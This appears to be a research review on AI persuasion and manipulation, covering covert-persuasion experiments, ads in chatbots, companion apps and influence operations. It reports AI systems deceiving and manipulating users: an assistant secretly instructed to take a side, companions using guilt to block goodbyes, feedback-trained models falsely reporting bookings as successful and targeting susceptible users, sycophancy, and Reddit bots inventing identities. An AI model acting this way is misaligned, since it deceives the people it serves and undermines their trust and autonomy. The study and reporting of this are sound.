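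Nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. The researchers had planned to survey everyone again four weeks later, but dropped the plan because the covert effect was so small. If the overt effect faded as quickly as in the British experiments with GPT-4o, it would have fallen after a month to between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

There is only weak evidence that extra mentions would not have helped. Velez and colleagues replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the first group's opinions moved no further. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 standard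 deviations more than the second, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference.

### Whether effective persuasion has to be overt

Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people overtly to have a meaningful effect, and that overt persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. Even covert persuasion did some harm to the assistant's reputation. People in the covert group agreed 0.13 points more than the control group, on a five-point scale, that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and were 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. Both differences were larger than the 0.05-point change in their views on UBI.

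Participants' trust and usage give less support to the idea of a backlash. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. However, the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which would have hidden any modest drop in use. It is therefore uncertain whether real customers would leave.

The claim that persuasion must be overt is harder to accept, because a side test on the same platform suggests otherwise. In July 2026, before the main experiment, the researchers randomly gave participants one of two assistants for about a week and paid them to discuss social media with it. One assistant gave a balanced account of how social media affects mental health. The other argued that the effects were good, and was instructed to leave out harms unless the user raised them, to search the web for favourable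 evidence and never to reveal that it was taking a side.

The two groups' opinions ended up 0.168 standard deviations apart, about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about UBI. The gap shrank to 0.101 three weeks later and to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, by the end of September.

The researchers treat this test as similar to overt persuasion because they had directed people to the topic. But the assistant hid its purpose, just as the UBI assistant did. The important difference seems to be that people in this test were already talking about the subject. If so, a company could covertly persuade people whenever they ask about something the company has an interest in, as the laptop shopper does.

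Most of the effect came from statements about harm. People who had talked to the favourable assistant were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 standard deviations at first and by about 0.1 after eight weeks. An assistant that leaves out the evidence for one side may therefore change what people think experts believe. The test can't show how much of the gap the favourable assistant caused, though, because the balanced one listed harms and may have made its users more worried. The test also wasn't pre-registered, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to an analysis plan.

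The main experiment may overstate or understate how far a company could shift opinions in practice. It tested a single policy on which opinions should be easy to move, and the payments and suggested questions created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the system prompt, kept it restrained, and did not train the model to persuade or feed it slanted sources about UBI. Participants had also agreed to a study that warned them they might encounter persuasive material. A company could make its assistant lean left or right on every subject instead of promoting one policy. That would create far more openings, although outsiders comparing the assistant's answers would have more chances to notice.

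### The price of starting a conversation

Political campaigns usually have to pay to start a conversation, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost. In two initial survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates. In the first experiment, chatbots and videos both raised support for giving illegal immigrants lower tuition fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later.

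The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, first offering nothing and then offering $1 for a conversation, and they also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. For each method,

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ effect per contact

With the lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the unpaid Meta advertisements work out at $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

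| | Cost per contact | Assumed effect per contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in their experiment, while the advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the advertisement's effect would remain outside a survey, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median answer was 14%, which would lower the cost of persuading a voter by video to about $7.

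A chatbot conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as showing someone the video, so it is cheaper per persuaded voter only if it is more persuasive in real life by an even larger factor. The published figures assume that it is 100 times as persuasive. Using the median expert's answer, it would be only about 7 times as persuasive, even if the chatbot lost none of its effect outside the experiment. It probably would lose some, since Chen and colleagues found signs that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Newer chatbots have been about 50% more persuasive than campaign videos in experiments, far too little to change this comparison. The range of $48 to $74 is therefore better read as a favourable case for the chatbot than as a forecast.

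Chatbot campaigns would also be hard to expand. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. They suspect even this estimate is too high, because people respond better to universities than to other organisations.

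### A month with a friendlier model

The UBI assistant had about one conversation with each person in which to persuade them, whereas a chatbot's manner is present in every message it writes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a warm or cold manner affects people over four weeks. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

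To control how much the model behaved like a companion, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its activations:

new activations = original activations + *λ* × *v*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *λ* sets its strength. At *λ* = 1 the model was effusive, told personal stories and claimed to have feelings. At *λ* = −1 it was formal and distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Kirk and colleagues tested five values of *λ*. They also randomised whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

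In the first session, people rated the companion-like models 11 points more engaging than the tool-like ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the companion-like models fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the tool-like models rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change.

Participants grew more attached by one measure. Their weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the companion-like models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Over the same month, they came to feel that the model understood them less.

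At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues describe this as twice as likely as in a separate group who had talked to the model only once, but the odds doubled, not the probability, which would put the other group's share at about 28%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Overall, the companion-like models did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the tool-like ones.

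Gausen describes the results as an addiction-like pattern in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. This fits about 23% of participants, who came to want the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a companion-like model instead of a tool-like one, one more person would show this pattern. For 45% of participants, both wanting and liking increased. After the month, users of companion-like models were also more interested in future AI companionship, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, although their wellbeing was no better.

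Moderately companion-like models, at about *λ* = 0.5, produced the strongest attachment and the most interest in future companionship. The typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. Developers usually train models on people's reactions to short conversations, when warmth is most appealing, so they could unintentionally make models that are close to the level that produces the most attachment.

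After a month, users of the companion-like models were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. Repetition can apparently shift a belief when every conversation carries the message. The model's claims to have feelings are a kind of message, even if its replies never included an argument that AI is conscious.

Kirk and colleagues did not test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade about anything else. A study could test this by combining the two designs. People would spend a month with a companion-like or a tool-like assistant, which would then argue for or against UBI.

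An assistant may also change what people do without being instructed to. Zhao and colleagues asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and spent more time with people in person, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. Most had been using AI for practical tasks, not for company. Knowing they had given it up may have affected how they described their mood, but asking a colleague for help is a change in behaviour, and it suggests that the assistant had been replacing some of those conversations.

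## Observation of commercial chatbots in use

Velez and colleagues had to build an assistant and recruit its users before they could study hidden persuasion over several weeks. Companies that run large commercial assistants already have users, and some now earn money from what those users buy. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns in ChatGPT and the ads were available in 89 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue at $1 billion by the end of August. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so this is less than a dollar per user per year, which gives OpenAI an obvious reason to seek more ad revenue.

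### Which assistants carry ads and what selects them

ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive ones. The ads are labelled and appear below the reply. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses an ad using the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI excludes political advertising and doesn't place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics.

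Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never see the conversations. They have little need to, because an advertiser such as a laptop maker can describe the kinds of conversation it wants to appear in, and OpenAI's system does the matching. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that this system uses a language model to interpret what a user wants across several turns. If a shopper mentions that she works on trains, the system can use that fact to select the laptop maker's ad without telling the laptop maker.

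OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, describes the selection as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the usual version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. The highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. With invented numbers:

| | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
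| Laptop maker A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Laptop maker B | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

B wins and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 per click. The weighting gives the shopper some protection, because A can't win just by outbidding B. But OpenAI selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", and advertisers can ask it to optimise a campaign for purchases. To the extent that the score predicts whether she will buy, a high score doesn't mean the laptop suits her.

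OpenAI has already changed its advertising terms. At launch, it promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to show the ad most relevant to the chat first, but it now also considers advertisers' bids. It also promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but by August it was offering "custom audiences", which on other platforms usually means lists of particular customers or people who resemble them. The guardrails may still exist, for instance as a minimum size for each audience, but OpenAI is moving towards finer targeting.

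Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, it would use people's chats with Meta AI to help select the ads, posts and videos they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it doesn't use conversations about health, politics, religion, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show ads. The announcement did not include the same commitment for posts and videos, which seem more likely than ads for products such as boots to affect someone's politics.

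*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Meta's revised privacy policy covers the assistant's replies and what other people tell the assistant about a user, as well as what users type about themselves. A man who asks Meta AI what to buy his sister for her new baby could therefore add to Meta's record of his sister.

Meta has a different rule for Muse, an agent that can send emails and make purchases. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse conversations are kept away from the company's ad systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that this separation depends only on Meta's policy until the company releases a planned version whose data Meta cannot read. People can use both assistants in WhatsApp and may not remember which rule applies to which.

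Google places ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google expanded them to ten more countries and introduced ads after follow-up questions in the United States. Google also appears to be preparing ads for its Gemini app. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind job listing for work on ads based on users' conversations with Gemini.

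| | Where the ads appear | Conversation data that may select them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go plans | Below the reply, or while it generates an image | Current chat, plus past chats and memory if personalisation is on |
| Meta AI | On Meta's other services | Text and voice chats, except on listed sensitive topics |
| Meta's Muse | Meta announced none | None, under Meta's policy |
| Google's AI Mode | Alongside the answer, or within a list of recommendations | The question and its follow-ups |

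Microsoft has carried ads in its chatbot since 2023, when it was still called Bing Chat. Musk told advertisers in August 2025 they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads.

### Whether the answers stay independent

OpenAI runs its ads on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. By default, ChatGPT can't see which ad the user is looking at, and advertisers can't change or rank its replies. If this works as described, a shopper can ask about a laptop, read that its battery is weak, and see an ad for the same laptop below the answer. This setup is closer to the search page in the e-book experiment, which barely steered anyone, than to the persuasive chatbot in that experiment.

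Google is testing ads that are mixed more closely into a chatbot's answers. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) introduced formats in which a paid entry, labelled "Sponsored", can appear inside AI Mode's own list of recommendations, with an explanation of the product written by the Gemini model. Google calls this explanation independent, but it also describes a similar format for shopping searches, in which Gemini explains why the advertiser's product may be the right choice. An explanation written for that purpose is unlikely to dwell on the product's flaws. Judging by the e-book experiment, the label may not help users much. However, Google's announcement gives no sign that Gemini criticises the unpaid entries, as the persuasive chatbots in that experiment did with rival books.

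An outsider could test a company's claim that its chatbot's answers are independent of advertising without access to the company's systems. She could put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads, and count how often the replies recommend an advertiser's product. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of replies that do so, she would need about 1,100 questions for each type of account. This test would catch a general slant, but could miss one that depends on what the chatbot remembers about a user, since new test accounts have no stored memories. It would also miss a slant that affects both types of account equally.

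Models can favour their developers even when no advertiser is involved. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test models from five companies for six kinds of undesirable behaviour. One was brand bias, such as recommending the developer's own chatbot when asked to compare several. Assessments by other models found at least one of the six behaviours in 48% of cases on average. This figure does not measure the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours. They also tested the models, which are now old, without the memory, search results and operator instructions of a finished product.

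### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and their operators usually benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each app, each ending with a goodbye. They checked whether the reply to the goodbye used any of six tactics, including guilt, pressure to answer and fear of missing out. One companion said it had just taken a selfie and asked whether the user wanted to see it. Others ignored the goodbye or, in role play, grabbed the user's arm.

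| App | Share of goodbyes that met a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, which news reports often quoted. Including Flourish, a wellbeing app, lowers it to 31%. Neither average is the rate a typical user would encounter, because the apps have different numbers of users and many people close an app without saying goodbye. The differences between apps are more informative. Each app's result is based on 200 goodbyes, so chance would shift it by at most about 7 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20, which is too little to explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Chai. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave when they say goodbye.

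De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect of such messages on about 3,300 American adults, using chatbots the researchers controlled. The manipulative farewells increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell, though from a low baseline, since few people keep writing after a neutral one. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Some of the tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that counts only minutes per session could adopt a message that drives customers away.

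These messages count as manipulation under the working definition because they exploit guilt and curiosity. But the audit can't show why the chatbots send them. A designer may have written instructions to delay goodbyes, or the model may be imitating clingy characters from fiction. Training may also have reinforced such replies because they keep people talking.

### How training on approval can teach a model to steer

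A developer can train a model on its users' reactions as follows:

1. The model answers many users, and the system records a sign of success, such as a thumbs-up or another message.
2. A reward model learns to predict that sign from the conversation.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that replies with high predicted scores become more likely.
4. The new version goes to users, and their reactions provide data for the next round.

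Nobody in this process has to want flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters people in 10% of its replies, and that users approve of 80% of flattering replies and 70% of frank ones. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training works perfectly under such a penalty,

new odds of flattery = old odds × *e*^(*d* ÷ *β*)

where *d* is the difference in approval, here 0.1, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. With *β* = 0.05, the share of flattering replies rises from 10% to 45%. With a weaker penalty of 0.02, it rises to 94%. A slight preference among users can therefore become a strong habit in the model.

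If a chatbot is trained to maximise engagement, measured by whether the user writes again, a polite farewell nearly always scores zero, while "Leaving already?" sometimes gets an answer. Training would therefore favour the second reply, even if no one at the company would have written it themselves.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained small models, including Llama 3 8B, on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. Some models learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, or to encourage a recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This could raise its score with the susceptible users without lowering its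 score with the rest, provided that the text contained some sign of who was susceptible.

That result is a reason not to rely on average behaviour when auditing a chatbot. If 2% of users can trigger a harmful reply, an auditor who tests 50 random users has a 36% chance of including none of them. However, simulated users might be easier to exploit than real ones, and the researchers used feedback much more directly than a careful company would.

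In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The update had done well in A/B tests, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. This is good evidence that the problem can arise by accident in a deployed product, although OpenAI had changed several things at once.

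*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again, so training models on user ratings would reward the replies that had these effects.

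Data from real conversations fits this. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from its consumer service, without people reading them. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by enthusiastically agreeing that the user was the victim of a plot. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. At 50 million conversations a day, the invented figure used earlier, that would be about 38,000 a day. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, so a developer who trained a model on those ratings without correction would get more such conversations.

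In these cases, unlike the hidden steering in the laptop store, the model usually pushes people further towards what they already think. A sycophantic assistant is therefore a poor tool for converting opponents of a tax policy, but it could serve an institution that profits from people's confidence, such as a broker whose customers trade more when they feel sure of themselves.

### What outsiders cannot observe

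Audits can establish that a practice exists and roughly how common it is, but not what users would have done without it. For example, OpenAI reports that one online retailer earned three times what it spent on ChatGPT ads over 28 days. If the retailer spent $1,000, the system credited the ads with $3,000 in sales. But if two thirds of those sales would have happened anyway, the ads caused only $1,000 in sales.

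Sharma and colleagues face the same limit. Their classifier finds conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, but it can't show that the chatbot caused the distortion. A user who already believed in a plot might have stayed just as convinced after talking to a friend or reading a forum. Comparing people who pay for an ad-free plan with people who don't would not solve the problem either, because the two groups differ in income and in how they use the assistant.

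The companies could measure these effects by withholding ads, or a new version of the model, from a random group of users. They routinely run tests of this kind, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. They also have the records needed to interpret the results, including what the system stored about each user, which ads it considered, how long people stayed and what they bought later. Outsiders mostly get summaries. OpenAI has reported that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few users dismissed them, but has not published the figures. A low dismissal rate could mean that people find the ads useful or that they ignore them.

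Rijo (2026) found in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* that an ad in AI Mode can appear as late as the fourth follow-up question. Google doesn't tell even the advertisers at which point in the conversation their ads appeared.

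## Reported attempts by states, campaigns and researchers

Outsiders learn about deliberate attempts to steer people mostly from leaks, regulators' searches and companies' own reports. These sources usually contain much more information about what an organisation built than about whether it worked. The best-known case, Cambridge Analytica, predates modern chatbots, but much of the worry about personal data in politics began with it.

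### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was the brand name of SCL, a political consultancy that worked mainly on American campaigns. The company claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data to find out what the company had actually done, and reported to Parliament in October 2020.

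The scheme that made the company notorious worked as follows:

1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and the app also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all.
2. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked" to estimate the personalities of both users and friends.
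3. In 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the results to SCL, which matched about 30 million American voters to its existing files by name, date of birth and location.
4. SCL used machine learning to give each voter further scores, such as how likely they were to be a Republican, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertisements.

The ICO found that the company had mostly used standard, freely available software. Its models predicted some attributes of the people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public statements. The marketing claim also looks inflated. It implies more than a trillion data points, but the figures in the ICO's letter suggest between a tenth and a third of that.

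The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, although many people believe it swung the result. The ICO also found that Kogan's data could not have been used in the campaign, because SCL had received data only on American voters.

The ICO could not establish whether any particular part of a campaign used Kogan's data, so its letter contains no estimate of how many votes the company changed. Facebook paid £500,000 over its handling of data, and SCL's director, Alexander Nix, received a seven-year ban from running companies, but neither penalty concerned changing votes. The case is good evidence that a firm can obtain intimate data on millions of people without their knowledge, but not that the firm could persuade them, especially as later experiments with advertisements matched to personality found small effects at best.

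### Undisclosed AI commenters on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment comes closer to showing an effect. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over four months, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments there without telling the forum's users, The Decoder reports. The bots invented identities to suit their arguments. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

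Users of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers counted these awards. Their draft paper suggested that, by this measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, Live Science reports. Linch puts the bots at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where contractors rated written arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile.

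The awards are a better measure than contractors' ratings, because the people who gave them didn't know they were in a study and had nobody to please. But many of the human comments were probably passing remarks, so beating the average comment is easier than beating a good debater. It is also unclear how much of the bots' success came from their arguments and how much from their invented life stories. Someone arguing about sexual violence may well defer to a person who claims to have survived it. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will lie too.

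The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", which fits the definition used here because the bots deceived people about who they were talking to. Reddit banned the accounts and, according to 404 Media, prepared formal legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Other researchers can't properly check the results, and few are likely to repeat the experiment.

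### GoLaxy's plans and its accounts

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson found plans for AI personas, fake people who could win a target's trust and adapt to what the target wrote. GoLaxy denied the claims and deleted parts of its website. Axios said in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that it could not verify the documents, which were not yet public. Vanderbilt has since released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

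Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, has produced the most detailed reading of the files. The Online Citizen reports the group's findings in *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that sell similar services. Readers can use the two sources to compare what GoLaxy planned with what it seems to have done.

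| | Described in the documents | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Files on 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household records | Sample profiles and screenshots in the files |
| Monitoring | Daily tracking of political topics and moods | A report on 634,448 online items shortly before Taiwan's January 2024 elections |
| Fake people | At least 100 personas, speaking three languages | Four social media accounts that Doublethink Lab links to the company |
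| Automatic posting | Hundreds of accounts run from one dashboard | Largely still in testing, according to Ohlberg |
| Changed opinions | A system to win "narrative battles" with the West | None |

There is strong evidence that GoLaxy monitored people, but only weak evidence that it communicated with them. Doublethink Lab linked four accounts to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers followed or befriended two of them. Ohlberg reports that researchers found the accounts in the files were at an early stage and showed no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns.

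It is also uncertain how personal the messages were meant to be. Goldstein describes personas made for a single target. The persona project that Doublethink Lab found was less ambitious and would have simulated the tastes and language of whole audiences, using ten scripted scenarios. A separate project would have sorted people in the news into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective", with at least 1,000 in each group. Those four labels could help identify whom to influence, but they are too broad to tailor a private argument to each person.

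Reports also differ on the American targets. The Record mentions dossiers on at least 117 Republican members of Congress, while The Online Citizen describes a dashboard with data on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. The two outlets may be describing separate parts of the files, or one may have misread them. A list of 117 chosen people would suggest targeting, whereas any political research firm might keep a database of the whole legislature.

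Some of the documents appear to be a pitch to the Academy's leaders, so GoLaxy had as much reason to exaggerate as Cambridge Analytica did. Even so, GoLaxy admits in the documents that creating large numbers of convincing accounts without the platforms noticing is a bottleneck. A better language model doesn't remove that problem, but Ohlberg thinks it eases the shortage of skilled staff who can write well in foreign languages.

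Ohlberg also gives a reason to doubt that these firms' methods work as well abroad. The firms built their business serving Chinese officials, whose careers can suffer if public anger escalates. In China, the authorities can flood a discussion with friendly comments and censor unfriendly ones, but on foreign platforms they can usually only add comments, so readers still see everything else.

### What OpenAI has caught

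AI companies can sometimes see how an influence operation works because its staff type their plans into the companies' chatbots. OpenAI has reported on such operations since 2024 and rates how far their content spreads on the six-point Breakout Scale. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

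Two China-linked operations from 2026 did no better. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) calls the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for posts in which they posed as Americans from various backgrounds. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reports that the posts and comics blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked Donald Trump's tariffs and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put it in the lowest category, for activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading further. Most of its posts got little or no visible engagement.

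OpenAI is not a neutral source, because it was a target of the second operation and sells the tool that both operations used. Its finding that the posts drew little engagement still seems credible, because likes and shares are public and others can count them. But engagement is only a rough measure of persuasion, since a person can read a post about electricity bills and believe it without liking or sharing it.

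OpenAI sees only the work that people do on its own models. A ChatGPT user who seemed to be connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a status report on a much larger operation, which had 300 operators in one province. The operation also ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, where no outside company could monitor their use.

Fake accounts have also promoted commercial interests. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network that had published thousands of posts promoting the chip maker Nvidia and attacking limits on its exports. The article traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. Tadepalli doubts that the posts changed anybody's mind. That seems likely to be right, since they were one-line remarks from strangers, but nobody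 has measured their effect.

### Grok's unprompted remarks

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt. Unlike the operators above, who had to find an audience, whoever made the edit could reach Grok's existing users without fake accounts or advertising.

People noticed at once because they asked about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, and got answers about South Africa. Many of the exchanges were public replies on the social network X, so users could compare them. The subtler remarks in the eight-week covert experiment made users only slightly more suspicious.

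The Grok incident therefore shows that people quickly notice a clumsy edit. It is little evidence of whether they would notice a careful one, such as an instruction to cite one side's sources first whenever somebody asks about South Africa. Nobody measured whether the remarks changed users' beliefs, and they may well have made people trust Grok less on the subject.

### The 2026 midterms

In 2026, American campaigns had access to much better models than the early influence operations did, and they didn't need to hide what they were doing. Tadepalli reports that they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterm elections, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Republicans did badly in the elections, and Tadepalli also reports that campaigns admitted the advertisements weren't very effective.

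A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. One got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters texted. Most of the experimental conversations were shorter, although people often leave long gaps between text messages.

### Where the effects should have appeared

Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use an AI like those that beat champion debaters in experiments, its effects should be visible somewhere. Tadepalli notes that influence operations get almost no engagement, and that midterm voters showed no sign of moving towards the side that used more AI. A late swing caused by AI advertising should have helped Republicans, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli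 concludes that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world, because participants have agreed to listen, tend to trust the AI and may not hold their views very strongly.

The election results are the weakest part of this argument. Like other advertisements, AI-generated ones run for 30 seconds, and viewers can't ask them questions. The experiments found that AI has an advantage in long conversations, so these findings don't suggest that $187 million of video would have an unusual effect. Republicans might also have done even worse without the videos.

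The chatbots are a fairer test, but their effect would have been too small to see. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 17,000 reply. In the experiment on the 2024 presidential race, a conversation shifted how people said they would vote by about 2 percentage points. At that rate, the campaign would gain 340 votes. Even with an effect of 20 points, as in some experiments on less familiar policies, it would gain 3,400, or about a third of a percentage point among the voters it texted. That would be undetectable in an election where the polls were off by four points. The midterm results are therefore what one would expect if AI persuaded people as well as it does in experiments but very few voters talked to it.

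One reply to Tadepalli, which has some merit, is that successful covert operations are hard to detect. Dataconomy (2025) reports that no one on r/changemyview flagged the AI comments during the study, and the GoLaxy documents became public only through a leak. The known operations are probably clumsier than average, because clumsy operations are more likely to be caught.

An operation that persuades large numbers of people through social media needs a large audience, and posts with millions of views would be noticed even if nobody knew who was behind them. An operation could more plausibly succeed unnoticed in private chats with an assistant, which nobody else reads. Even there, the one long experiment found a small effect, which Velez and colleagues compare to the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. A popular assistant could be having an effect of that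 size today without anyone knowing, because detecting it would require a control group.

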